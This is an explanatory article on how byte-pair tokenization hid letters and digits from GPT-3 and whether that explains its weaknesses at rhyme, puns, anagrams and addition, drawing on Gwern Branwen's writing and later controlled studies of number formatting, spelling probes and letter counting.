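# Gwern Branwen on tokenization and GPT-3's failures at rhyme, puns, anagrams and arithmetic

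## How GPT-3 read text and what Gwern Branwen concluded

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* as a network with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI trained it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, only to predict the next token from the tokens before it. A token is a chunk of text, from a single byte to a whole word or more, that the model receives as a number. A fixed program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before it reaches the model. People set GPT-3 a task without changing its parameters, by writing a prompt, the text for it to continue. They often put a few solved examples before the question (a few-shot prompt).

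Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who had already trained GPT-3's smaller predecessor GPT-2 to write poetry, got access to the test version of OpenAI's interface in June 2020 and began a long web page of GPT-3's creative writing. Along with poems, parodies and advice on prompts, Gwern argued there that GPT-3 did badly at rhymes, puns, anagrams and some arithmetic because the tokenizer hid the letters, digits and sounds on which these tasks depend. Readers were already summarizing the argument in July 2020, but Gwern has kept revising the page, which now mixes remarks from different years. The passage on rhyme cites papers from 2021 and 2022, and one note describes a translation made in March 2025, so the latest work that a passage cites is the best guide to its date.

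### Byte-pair encoding

The tokenizer behind GPT-3 uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method that repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of adjacent bytes with a single unused byte. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to split words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation models of the time had fixed vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, with no entry for an unfamiliar name or a new German compound. The paper's method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new unit, for a chosen number of rounds. Common words end up as single units, and rare words can still be built from smaller ones.

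Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* illustrates the procedure with words such as "hug", "pug", "pun" and "bun". Suppose a corpus contains "hug" three times and the other three words once each. Each letter starts as its own unit. The most frequent pair is u+g, with three occurrences from "hug" and one from "pug", so it becomes the unit "ug". The most frequent pair is then h+ug, with three occurrences. After that merge, only u+n still occurs more than once.

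| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | The words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | h·u·g, p·u·g, p·u·n, b·u·n |
| 1 | u + g | 4 | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n |
| 2 | h + ug | 3 | hug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n |
| 3 | u + n | 2 | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un |

Three merges have enlarged the vocabulary from six units to nine and shortened the corpus from eighteen units to nine. "Pun" and "bun" share the token "un", so their rhyme is still visible in the tokens. "Hug" and "pug" also rhyme, but "hug" is one token and "pug" is "p" plus "ug", so they share no token. The only reason for the difference is that "hug" was frequent enough to merge completely.

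The model receives only the number assigned to each chunk. If the six letters take the numbers 1 to 6 in alphabetical order and the merged units take 7, 8 and 9, then "hug" arrives as 8 and "pug" as 5, 7. Nothing in the numbers 7 and 8 shows that both units end in "ug". As Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) describe in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, the number is then used to look up a row in a table. That row is a list of numbers called the token's embedding, and the rest of the network works on it. Training adjusts the embeddings so that they help to predict text. The spelling of a token is never one of the inputs, so the model has to infer whatever it knows about the spelling from the text around the token.

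### The tokenizer that GPT-3 inherited

GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which Radford, Wu and colleagues described in the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They built it on bytes because 256 byte values can encode any text, whereas starting from all Unicode characters would have taken more than 130,000 entries before any merges. The final vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Merging by frequency alone wasted entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they blocked merges between different categories of character, such as letters and punctuation. They made an exception for the space, which can merge with the word that follows it.

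A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist catalogued the effects of that exception on GPT-2 in a post called *bpe blues*. Inside a sentence, " example" with a leading space is a different token from "example" without one, and each has a capitalized counterpart with its own number. The vocabulary therefore holds several versions of the same words, and the model has to learn word by word that they correspond. The versions can also split into tokens differently. In lower case and after a space, "farther" is a single token, but at the start of a sentence it becomes " F", "art" and "her", which the model has to produce one at a time. Nostalgebraist also points out that choosing the token " F" is not the same as choosing a word that begins with F, since common words such as " For" have their own tokens. This is awkward for anyone who wants a poem in which every line begins with a given letter.

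OpenAI had practical reasons for accepting this. At the time, language models that worked on raw bytes did worse than models that worked on words, and Radford and colleagues saw a similar gap when they trained their own byte-level models. A model of this type can also take in only a limited stretch of text at once, called its window, and the computation needed to relate each token to the earlier ones grows steeply with the length of the text. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, or some 1,400 words at the average of about 0.7 words per token that Brown and colleagues report, though Gwern put it at 500 to 1,000 words. Gwern estimated that the encoding fits up to three times as much text into the window as single characters would. With letters as units, GPT-3's window would have held only a few hundred words, too few for a few-shot prompt with many examples.

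### A strong model with an odd set of weaknesses

GPT-3 had 116 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and Gwern found it plainly better at most kinds of writing. Gwern used to read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find one worth showing, but with a good prompt, GPT-3 needed only about five. It also wrote satire and literary parody with ease. Yet it improved less than Gwern expected on rhyme, puns, alliteration, anagrams, acrostics (poems whose initial letters spell something) and arithmetic. It could rhyme, sometimes quite well, but its rhyming had improved much less than its other writing. These are the impressions of one experienced user who selected the samples, so they establish that there is a pattern but don't measure its size.

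When Gwern asked GPT-3 for cat puns, it offered the line "You didn't eat all my fish, did you?" and explained that one could replace "fish" with "cats". A pun does substitute one word for another, but these two words sound nothing alike. GPT-3 could evidently describe what a pun was and imitate the form of one, but it did not choose words that sounded alike.

Gwern had read nostalgebraist's post in the days of GPT-2 and had not known what to make of it. GPT-2 was poor at so many things that its failure to rhyme needed no special explanation. GPT-3 could parody a novelist but still couldn't rhyme, so general weakness no longer explained the failure. The tasks it failed all depend on units smaller than a token. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had noticed the difficulty too, remarking that success on their word-scrambling tests requires not only handling tokens but "understanding and pulling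 apart their substructure". Gwern applied the same idea to verbal humour and verse, though at times quite tentatively. In a Reddit thread about the page, Gwern reported that GPT-3's alliterative poems got much better once the prompt contained examples of alliteration, and added, "the BPE thing again, possibly".

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The tokenizer turns text into token numbers before training begins. GPT-3 therefore does not receive the letters inside a token, either while it learns or when someone uses it.
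2. The cuts follow frequency, not spelling or sound. Words that look and sound alike may have no token in common, and the same word or number may fall into different pieces depending on capitals, spaces and context.
3. A rule that is simple in terms of letters becomes a long list of exceptions in terms of tokens. Gwern's example is a poem in which every word starts with "s". The single letter has one number, while a name like "Sally" might arrive as "Sal", "l" and "y", and none of those three is the token for "s".
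4. GPT-3 can still pick up such regularities, but only by a detour. It has to register that the various tokens which can carry a certain sound tend to turn up in rhyming places with certain others, and it has to do this pair by pair. In effect it memorizes pairs of words.
5. A larger model with more training text memorizes more pairs, so it improves gradually, with no sudden breakthrough, and fails when someone asks for an uncommon rhyme. Its ability to define and discuss puns depends on meanings, which tokens carry well enough, and so that ability is much better.

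The condition in the first two steps can be called BPE blindness, a model's inability to see directly the letters, digits or sounds inside its tokens. This is a fact about the input and needs no experiment to establish, but how much follows from it is doubtful. Gwern writes that the encoding means "the knowledge of phonetics is erased from the training data", which is too strong. The encoding splits rare words into small pieces, down to single letters in the extreme case. People also spell words out and compile rhyming lists, and dictionaries print pronunciations. Gwern found that GPT-3 knew more of the International Phonetic Alphabet, the standard notation for pronunciation, than one would have guessed. GPT-3's training text therefore contained some evidence about sounds, though it was scarce and scattered. We can't tell from the argument alone whether it was enough for a network of that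 size.

Rhyme also depends on pronunciation, which English spelling does not reliably show. Addition does not have this problem, because the digits contain all the information needed. "Dough", "cough" and "rough" all end in "-ough" but do not rhyme, so a model that received every letter would still have to learn pronunciation from somewhere.

### Three predictions and two kinds of failure

If the explanation is right, rewriting a problem so that its letters or digits become visible should help. Gwern reported some support for this from the start, in sums with commas in the numbers and anagrams with spaces between the letters. This is the most telling of the page's three predictions, because someone who thinks GPT-3 is simply bad at such puzzles has no reason to expect added spaces to help, especially when they triple the text's length in tokens.

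Gwern predicted the opposite for rhyme, saying there would be "no clever prompt programming trick which suddenly makes it fluently rhyme". Many users tried to find one, some to prove Gwern wrong, and Gwern reports that they failed. A single good prompt would have refuted the prediction. Still, its success is weaker evidence for the tokenization explanation than it looks, because the prompts would also have failed if GPT-3 rhymed badly for some other reason.

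The remaining prediction was that "scaling will deliver only minor improvements" in rhyme, where scaling means training larger models on more text. Gwern later softened this in a passage near a remark dated June 2024, accepting that larger models can solve rhyming "to some degree" because they memorize more and more rhyming pairs, but maintaining that changing the tokenizer is the better fix. This milder prediction is hard to test from rhymed verse alone. A model that has memorized nearly all the rhymes poets use will write much the same poems as one that has learned how words sound, so telling them apart would require testing them on unusual or invented words.

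Gwern's explanation makes opposite predictions about spacing and rhyme because it covers two different situations. In the first, the model can do the task, but its ability is concealed until someone rewrites the problem so that the relevant units are visible. In the second, the model never learned the ability because its training text, as encoded, did not show the pattern, so no rewriting of the question can help.

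If "hug" and "pug" from the toy corpus are written with spaces between the letters, the model receives h, u, g and p, u, g, two sequences with the same ending. A model that has learned elsewhere how to use single letters can now compare them, so its earlier failure came only from how the words were presented. The spacing doesn't help a model that never learned that such endings tend to rhyme. A better prompt is enough to bring out a concealed ability, but an unlearned one requires new training, probably with another encoding. If a rewritten prompt succeeds where the plain one failed, with the same solved examples in both, the model must already have had the ability, since its parameters have not changed. If every rewritten prompt fails, the ability may be unlearned, or nobody may have found the right prompt yet. Both explanations remain possible under Gwern's own maxim that sampling can prove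 the presence of knowledge but not the absence.

Gwern makes both claims, but about different tasks. For arithmetic, anagrams and acrostics, Gwern thinks GPT-3 has a concealed ability, because it does poorly with ordinary text and much better when the formatting exposes the digits or letters. For rhyme and puns, Gwern thinks the ability is missing, which is what the sentence about erased phonetics means. Gwern argues that a network of this kind could have learned puns from differently encoded text, but that GPT-3, as OpenAI trained it, had not. This explains how Gwern can blame "an encoding issue rather than any intrinsic inability" for the cat puns and then, after GPT-3 botches more explanations of jokes, call the inability "fundamental".

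Gwern is less certain about rhyme than the flat prediction suggests. He tried several phonetic spellings in the prompt without a breakthrough, yet says it remained untested whether GPT-3 would rhyme fluently "given a proper encoding". This leaves open the possibility that GPT-3 had learned to rhyme, since no encoding of the prompt could have produced an ability it never learned.

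## Arithmetic and what a failed prompt shows

Arithmetic is the easiest task on Gwern's list to test. A sum has one right answer, and a tester can write the same numbers in several ways and measure the model's accuracy with each.

### How GPT-3 received numbers

Schoolchildren learn to add in columns of digits, but GPT-3's tokens don't line up with those columns. In a follow-up to *bpe blues*, nostalgebraist ran the numbers from 0 to 9999 through the tokenizer, each with a space in front. All one- and two-digit numbers are single tokens. Of the three-digit numbers, 45% are one token and 55% are two, and nostalgebraist found no pattern in which ones split. The first number to split is 362, which becomes 3 and 62. 485 becomes 48 and 5, but 495 becomes 4 and 95. Among the four-digit numbers, 2500 is a single token, 3500 is 35 and 00, and 4500 is 4 and 500.

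A model adding 3500 to 4500 can't simply line up their first tokens, because the first token of 3500 is 35, which counts hundreds, and the first token of 4500 is 4, which counts thousands. It has to work out what each token is worth from the tokens that follow. Nostalgebraist thought this made arithmetic look much harder, but had once thought the same about words, which GPT-3 handled very well. Nostalgebraist therefore suggested that "maybe it doesn't matter, somehow".

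### Commas and the first reversals

Soon after GPT-3's release, a user named Matt Brockman tested it on thousands of sums of different sizes. Its accuracy rose several-fold when the numbers had commas, and adding dollar signs raised it a little further. Gwern argued that commas help because they break a long number into groups of at most three digits, so the model's input contains fewer kinds of token and uses them more consistently.

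GPT-3 reliably got the sum 34957 + 70764, from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, wrong. Gwern added commas to the numbers and also changed two sampling settings. Gwern lowered the temperature to 0.15, so that GPT-3 would less often pick a token other than the most probable one, and had the interface generate 20 continuations and return the one GPT-3 rated most probable. GPT-3 then repeated the sum in dollars and gave the correct answer, 105,721.

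The same changes overturned a published result. In *GPT-3*, a 2020 commentary, Floridi and Chiriatti reported that the model solved "x + 4 = 10" but answered 50000 when asked to solve "x + 40000 = 100000". After this test and two others, on meaning and ethics, they judged GPT-3 to be as intelligent as an old typewriter. Gwern got the correct answer, 60,000, using commas, a low temperature and the best of 20 continuations.

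*Imitating Imitation*, a reply to the commentary, complains that Floridi and Chiriatti did not report their settings. It also points out that OpenAI had already measured this weakness. GPT-3 scored 80.2% on three-digit addition, 25% on four-digit addition and 10% on five-digit addition. One wrong answer with numbers of a size at which GPT-3 usually fails adds little to those figures. OpenAI's results also don't suggest that GPT-3 merely recites sums. It scored 94.2% on 2,000 three-digit subtractions, only two of which OpenAI found in the training text with their answers.

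Gwern's reversals don't isolate the effect of the commas, though, because the settings changed at the same time. A change in settings can greatly affect accuracy by itself. In *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4*, Loeber (2024) raised GPT-4's accuracy at addition from 70% to 93.5% by setting the temperature to zero and changing nothing else. Gwern reported that GPT-3 kept failing without commas and gave all its answers low probabilities, but published no comparison in which only the commas differed.

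If commas did improve GPT-3's arithmetic, the reason may not be that they made the tokens more regular. Gwern suggested that GPT-3 might have learned arithmetic mainly from business writing, where commas and dollar signs are normal, so they would help because they are familiar. Brockman later suspected the order in which GPT-3 writes digits more than the tokens. People add from right to left because each carry affects the digit to its left, but GPT-3 writes the leftmost digit first and has to predict every carry. This may well be why sums are hard for it, but it doesn't explain why commas would help, since GPT-3 writes from left to right with or without them.

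### A controlled test on later models

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested these explanations on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have a more regular tokenizer than GPT-3's. It has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and it splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left. Adding commas to a number makes it group the digits from the right instead. Singh and Strouse used numbers of seven to nine digits, gave eight solved examples in the same format before each question, and set the temperature to zero. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

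One of their sums shows what the commas change. The dots mark the boundaries between groups of digits.

| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830·208·0 | 8·302·080 |
| Second number | 352·945·6 | 3·529·456 |
| Answer | 118·315·36 | 11·831·536 |

Commas line up the groups, so the last group in each row holds the hundreds, tens and ones, and the middle group holds the thousands. Without commas, the 830 and the 352 both count ten-thousands, but the 118 counts hundred-thousands, because the final carry made the answer one digit longer and moved all its group boundaries. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) gives a simpler example. The number 1000 splits into 100 and 0 from the left but into 1 and 000 from the right, which keeps the last three digits together when a carry adds a digit in front.

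If misalignment causes the errors, sums whose answer is longer than both addends should go wrong most often. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 100 sums for each combination of lengths. Without commas, it got only 8.25% of the sums with longer answers right. Its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In the table, 830 plus 352, with a carry of 1 from the next group, makes 1183. That is too long for one token, so the fourth digit, 3, spills over into the next group of the answer. The number of carries made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that the failed sums were simply harder.

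GPT-3.5 got about 94% of sums right without commas when the answer was as long as one of the addends, even though many of those sums had addends of different lengths, whose digit groups do not line up with each other. Its accuracy fell when the answer's groups matched neither addend's.

Singh and Strouse also tested whether commas helped GPT-3.5 only because they are familiar in numbers. They replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs and number signs, so that one number read 8#302#080, and accuracy hardly changed. Few people write numbers with number signs in them, so familiarity can't be the main reason. Commas might also help by lengthening the text, since the model does a round of computation for every token. To test this, Singh and Strouse added spaces around the plus and equals signs, or put separators where the tokenizer already cut, as in 830,208,0. Neither change restored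 the accuracy.

When GPT-3.5 was given the plain numbers and told to rewrite the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the commas were there from the start. This is a clear case of a concealed ability, because GPT-3.5 could regroup digits and add them, but when given plain numbers it didn't do both unless prompted.

The result carries over to GPT-3 only in part. GPT-3's vocabulary lacks tokens for some three-digit strings, so some groups still split after the commas go in. An experiment on Codex, a GPT-3 model for writing code, also had the opposite result. In *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) gave Codex three solved examples in the prompt. When they exposed every digit by putting separators between them, the model failed at sums it had managed in plain form. It improved a lot once the examples spelled out each column and carry,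 but still scored lower than on plain numbers. Akyürek and Akyürek suspect that the method GPT-3 learned does not work digit by digit. So making the digits visible helps only if the model has learned to calculate with single digits.

### Whether the encoding prevents learning

These tests all used models that had already been trained. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021), Nogueira, Jiang and Lin studied how the format of numbers affects learning. They trained T5, a Google language model, on 1,000 sums at a time and wrote the numbers in seven ways.

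With ordinary numerals, T5 barely learned to add two-digit numbers and got nothing right at five digits or more. Spaces between the digits helped, but accuracy fell to zero at 15 digits, perhaps because the model had to count places to know each digit's value. The best formats had the place value written next to each digit, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". With these formats, T5 scored close to 100% at 15 digits and could learn to add numbers of up to 60 digits.

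With enough training examples, T5 reached at least 97% accuracy in every format, including ordinary numerals, and the difference between formats nearly vanished. A poor encoding made addition slower to learn, but not impossible. T5 didn't learn a general rule in any format, as it failed on numbers longer than those in its training data, and a better tokenizer would not have fixed that.

### Long sums on models from 2024 and 2025

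Later models still made mistakes related to tokens, but on much longer numbers. In *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues gave models 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B without tools, then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro again with permission to run code. Every model without tools became less accurate as the numbers grew, and most were making noticeably many errors by 20 digits. With code, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better, and it went wrong mainly when it didn't run any code or miscopied the result. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't show what the newest systems can do.

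GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three digits. Its tokenizer also cuts digits into threes from the left, so numbers of any other length end in a shorter token. Bie and colleagues traced many of its errors to misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had been shifted left or right. For example, the correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but if the second number is shifted one place to the right, the answer begins 567900. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also seem to use three-digit tokens, most often misaligned numbers by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which receive single digits, most often misaligned them by one.

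The other common error was a wrong carry in a borderline column, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. These errors seem to have little to do with tokens. They occurred roughly as if the model had the same small chance *p* of failing at each borderline column, so a sum with *n* such columns would be right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 2%, a sum with 15 borderline columns would be right only 74% of the time. Together, the two types of error account for 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

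Models that received every digit separately made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that long tokens may even help to keep numbers aligned, and that the trouble comes from mixing tokens of different lengths. BPE blindness therefore does cause arithmetic errors, but removing it doesn't make a model good at long addition.

### Can a failed prompt prove anything?

Gwern's maxim that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence relies on the fact that success by luck is rare in a task like addition. There are 900,000 six-digit numbers, so a model that produces 105,721 without having seen it in the prompt has very probably not guessed. A wrong answer can have many causes. Gwern checks four of them first:

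- the context window is too short for the problem;
- the prompt is poor;
- the encoding hides something the model needs;
- random sampling has spoiled an answer that the model had rated highly.

Only after ruling these out does Gwern consider that language models may be unable to do the task.

Gwern compares this with giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes the examiner. Only a high score is informative, because the child could easily fail on purpose but could hardly ace the test by accident. The comparison is fair but limited. An examiner usually knows from other sources that the child can speak and reason, whereas prompts were most of the evidence anyone had about GPT-3 in 2020.

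The maxim's claim about presence also needs qualifying, because a prompt can succeed without showing that the model has the ability. A guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and a tester who tries fifty prompts and shows only the best one has selected the result. A prompt can also supply part of the ability. When Akyürek and Akyürek wrote out each column and carry, Codex only had to follow a method of adding instead of finding one.

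A more serious worry is that the maxim can excuse any failure. Someone who believes GPT-3 can do a task can always reply that nobody has found the right prompt yet, and if no number of failures counts against the belief, we learn nothing about GPT-3 from it. In practice Gwern did accept negative results, most clearly on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of digits has an even or odd number of 1s. Someone had asked about it on the forum LessWrong, under the title *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task*. Gwern put spaces between the digits to rule out tokenization as the cause of failure, but GPT-3 mostly just copied the previous line. Gwern then looked at the probabilities GPT-3 gave to 0 and 1 as the next token, which stayed close to 50:50 however many solved examples the prompt contained.

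This is much better evidence than a string of wrong answers. A model with even a slight grasp of parity should favour the right digit, and more examples should strengthen that preference. GPT-3 showed no preference at all. Gwern concluded that it could not do the task, though a later note added that it might succeed by "somewhat cheating", that is, by writing out a series of steps. Parity depends on every digit in the string, and GPT-3 can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token. The test is therefore strong evidence that GPT-3 could not answer immediately, but it leaves open whether GPT-3 could follow a written procedure.

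Bie and colleagues object to this approach. They tried several other prompts and found none that did significantly better. They think the wording of a question should make little difference to an intelligent system if the meaning is plain. This is a reasonable standard for people who rely on a model, since they paste in numbers with and without commas and need the right total either way. But it is a standard of reliability, and an unreliable model can still have the ability. With commas, GPT-3.5 missed only 25 of 1,300 sums of all lengths, so it could add, but it got only 8.25% of one class of sums right without commas and should not have been trusted with numbers written that way.

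### A disputed verdict

The same disagreement was behind an argument about GPT-3's common sense. In August 2020, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. Marcus and Davis (2020) wrote that "GPT's fundamental flaws remain" and that its performance was unreliable. OpenAI had refused them access, so they first tried their questions on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They discarded the questions that the game handled reasonably and kept no record of them. Douglas Summers-Stay, a researcher with access, then ran the rest on GPT-3 itself.

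In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis published all 157 results: 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They call these numbers "essentially meaningless" because they had chosen hard questions, screened them and included near-duplicates. Gwern focused on the screening, which used AI Dungeon. The game's makers had trained its model further on adventure stories and changed its sampling, and GPT-3 solved about half of the questions that the game had failed. A failure in the game was therefore poor evidence that GPT-3 would fail too.

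The remaining failures are harder to dismiss, but many depended on the settings. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once at temperature zero and once with some randomness. In one prompt, a dining table is too wide for the doorway. At temperature zero GPT-3 had the host saw the door in half, and with randomness it sensibly suggested taking the table apart. In another, about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, GPT-3 gave a sensible answer at temperature zero but brought up an association of crematoria with randomness. No single setting gave the best answer every time. By Gwern's maxim, the good answers show that GPT-3 had some common sense, although a sensible sentence is easier to produce by luck than a six-digit sum. The mix of good and bad answers does support Marcus and Davis's claim that GPT-3 was unreliable.

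Marcus had made a similar case against GPT-2 a year earlier, with examples of its blunders. The LessWrong post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports that GPT-3 handled every example its author had retried. That is a good reason not to infer from one model's failures what later models will be unable to do. GPT-3's success is not evidence that GPT-2 had a hidden ability, because GPT-3 was a different model with far more training.

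## Anagrams, spelling and letter counting

OpenAI had already tested GPT-3 on anagrams and similar letter puzzles before Gwern had access to the model.

### OpenAI's word-scrambling tests

Brown and colleagues took 10,000 common English words of 5 to 14 letters, distorted them in five ways and asked GPT-3 to restore them. Each prompt began with 100 solved examples.

| Task | Example | GPT-3's accuracy |
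|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 66.9% |
| Solve an anagram that keeps the first two and last two letters in place | opoepnnt → opponent | 40.2% |
| Undo a cycling of the letters | lyinevitab → inevitably | 38.6% |
| Solve an anagram that keeps only the first and last letters in place | criroptuon → corruption | 15.1% |
| Restore a reversed word | stcejbo → objects | 0.4% |

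GPT-3 scored below 9% on every task when the prompt contained no solved examples, so it must have learned much of how to do the tasks from the prompt.

GPT-3 did best when symbols stood between the letters, as Gwern's explanation would predict. But this isn't a clean test, because the letters in that task are already in order and GPT-3 only had to leave out the symbols. Brown and colleagues pointed out that the anagram and cycling tasks require searching for a word that fits as well as taking tokens apart.

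GPT-3 almost never succeeded at reversal, even though the task needs no search because each string has only one answer. The anagrams leave some letters in place, and GPT-3's score rose from 15.1% when only the first and last letters stayed fixed to 40.2% when the first two and last two did. Fixing more letters reduces the number of possible words, but it may also preserve a familiar piece of the word for GPT-3 to recognize, which reversal rarely does.

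### Spaced-out letters

Gwern informally tried the same anagrams with and without spaces between the letters. The spaces give each letter the same token in the scrambled word as in the answer, and GPT-3 seemed to do considerably better with them. Acrostics didn't work when Gwern typed them normally, but they did when the prompt exposed the relevant letters. Gwern also tried letter analogies in the style of Copycat, a program associated with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. These puzzles show a change to one string of letters and ask for the same change to another, such as ijk to ijl. GPT-3 failed one of them without spaces and solved it with spaces, though it still failed others. Gwern gave no success rates, so the tests suggest that spacing can help but don't show how often.

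Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran a controlled version on a later model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fed it text as single-letter tokens without adding spaces, so only the tokenization changed. Accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. On a task close to an acrostic, finding five words whose initials spell a given string, it rose from 49.7% to 57.4%. But on CUTE, a broader benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation, the same change lowered the score from 68.0% to 52.7%. The instructions were also split into single letters, which may have made them harder for the model to understand.

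Models also seem to turn single letters back into words. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models quiz questions in single-letter tokens and looked for the usual tokens in the models' internal activations. They recovered between 51% and 97% of those tokens, depending on the model and the quiz. When they removed this information from the early layers onwards, the models answered far fewer questions correctly. A model that reassembles words can follow a spaced-out question without working on its letters, which may be why exposing the letters helped Llama so little.

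These results come from models trained further to follow instructions, which the original GPT-3 was not. Zheng and colleagues found that models trained only to continue text produced gibberish after single-letter input, apparently because the input resembled misspelled writing and the models continued in the same style. Putting spaces between letters, as Gwern did, may have worked better with GPT-3, since people sometimes write words that way.

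### How models learn spelling they never see

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, tested how much language models learn about spelling from context by training a small separate network to write out a token's letters from its embedding alone. They trained this probe on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 32.9% of them perfectly from the embeddings of a mid-sized GPT-2, and 31.8% from those of RoBERTa-Large. When they gave it random numbers instead of embeddings, it spelled none correctly.

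Some of this success came from related words, because a probe that has learned to spell "dog" can easily spell "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed the tokens most similar to the test tokens from the training set, GPT-2's score fell to 17.9%.

Gwern cites the one-third figure to show how badly these models spell, while Itzhak and Levy thought it surprisingly high for models that had never received spellings. Learning to spell a third of the vocabulary from context is a lot, but it's a poor basis for solving anagrams. The figure is also a minimum, because the layers after the embedding may add more information about the letters.

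One explanation of how models learn spelling, which *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) credits to Kaushal and Mahowald, is that tokenizers split related strings in different ways. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, sometimes encodes "farther" as one token and sometimes as three. A model that learns to treat both versions as the same word also gets clues about the letters in the single token. The inconsistency that Gwern blamed for GPT-3's trouble with letters may therefore be part of how GPT-3 learned some of its spelling.

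More recent work distinguishes what a model stores about a word from what it computes when prompted. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) examined 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect properties such as a word's last letter, then tested them on words outside the training set. One prompt asked for the last letter of "cat", while another only stated that the word "cat" appears in the sentence.

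In the sentence without a question, the probes could identify the first, last and most frequent letters at the word itself in all 16 models, more accurately than guesses based on facts such as the word's length. About 70% of this information was already in the embedding. Larger models did not reliably store more of it.

Asking the question produced a second signal at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. The part of this signal that grew with model size appeared in the later layers. The last letter was harder to read there than at the word in the smallest model, but easier in the largest. The probes could not read word length at the word, but they could read it at the end of the prompt when the question was about length. Larger models therefore seem to be better at making such information available on demand. Acharya and colleagues can't tell whether the models calculate something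 new or only rearrange stored information into a form that a simple probe can read.

### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

Acharya and colleagues trained each probe on hundreds of labelled words, enough to find whatever pattern in the model's activations went with a letter. The model got at most three examples, and to answer correctly it had to carry the information from the word to the end of the prompt and turn it into the right output token. On last letters, the probe beat the model's own answers by about 42 percentage points in the smallest models. The gap was about one point in the largest, partly because the probe was already close to 100% and had little room to improve.

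A model can also encode a letter count in its early layers and then suppress it in later ones. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a 2026 paper, describes this for prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is".

A successful probe is therefore weaker evidence than a successful prompt, because it shows that the model has some information about the letters but not that any prompt could get a correct answer from it.

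### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

In 2024, counting the r's in "strawberry" became the best-known example of this weakness. Even the largest models answered that there were two. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that many models have since improved on this question, but that recent ones still make mistakes on small variants of it. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". It splits versions with capitals, spaces or punctuation differently, and Rabe and colleagues counted 22 different tokens in a short list of such versions.

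The cuts don't make counting impossible. As *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out, the number of r's in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens:

r("strawberry") = r("str") + r("aw") + r("berry") = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

A model could in principle count the letters in a word by storing the letter counts of every token in its vocabulary and adding up the counts for the tokens in that word. It can fail because it never learned which letters some token contains, which is a result of BPE blindness, or because it doesn't combine the counts correctly.

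To find out which matters more, Uzan and Pinter tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on strings of 4 to 10 characters from ordinary text. Counting a given letter, as in the famous "strawberry" question, was the easiest kind of task in the benchmark, and the models got it right 77% of the time on average. They were much worse at locating letters, with 44% for a letter's first occurrence and 32% for its last.

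Models made more counting errors when words were longer and true counts were higher. The average correlation with accuracy was −0.21 for word length and −0.31 for the true count, but only −0.05 for the number of tokens. For locating letters, the length of the token containing the letter mattered more. It was the strongest predictor of error in GPT-4o, the best model, as one would expect if long tokens obscure where their letters are.

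Uzan and Pinter conclude that tokenization plays a small part in counting errors. Their result shows that how a tokenizer splits a word matters little. It can't show how well the models would have counted without tokens, because the models received every word as tokens, and even a word split in two hides most of its letters.

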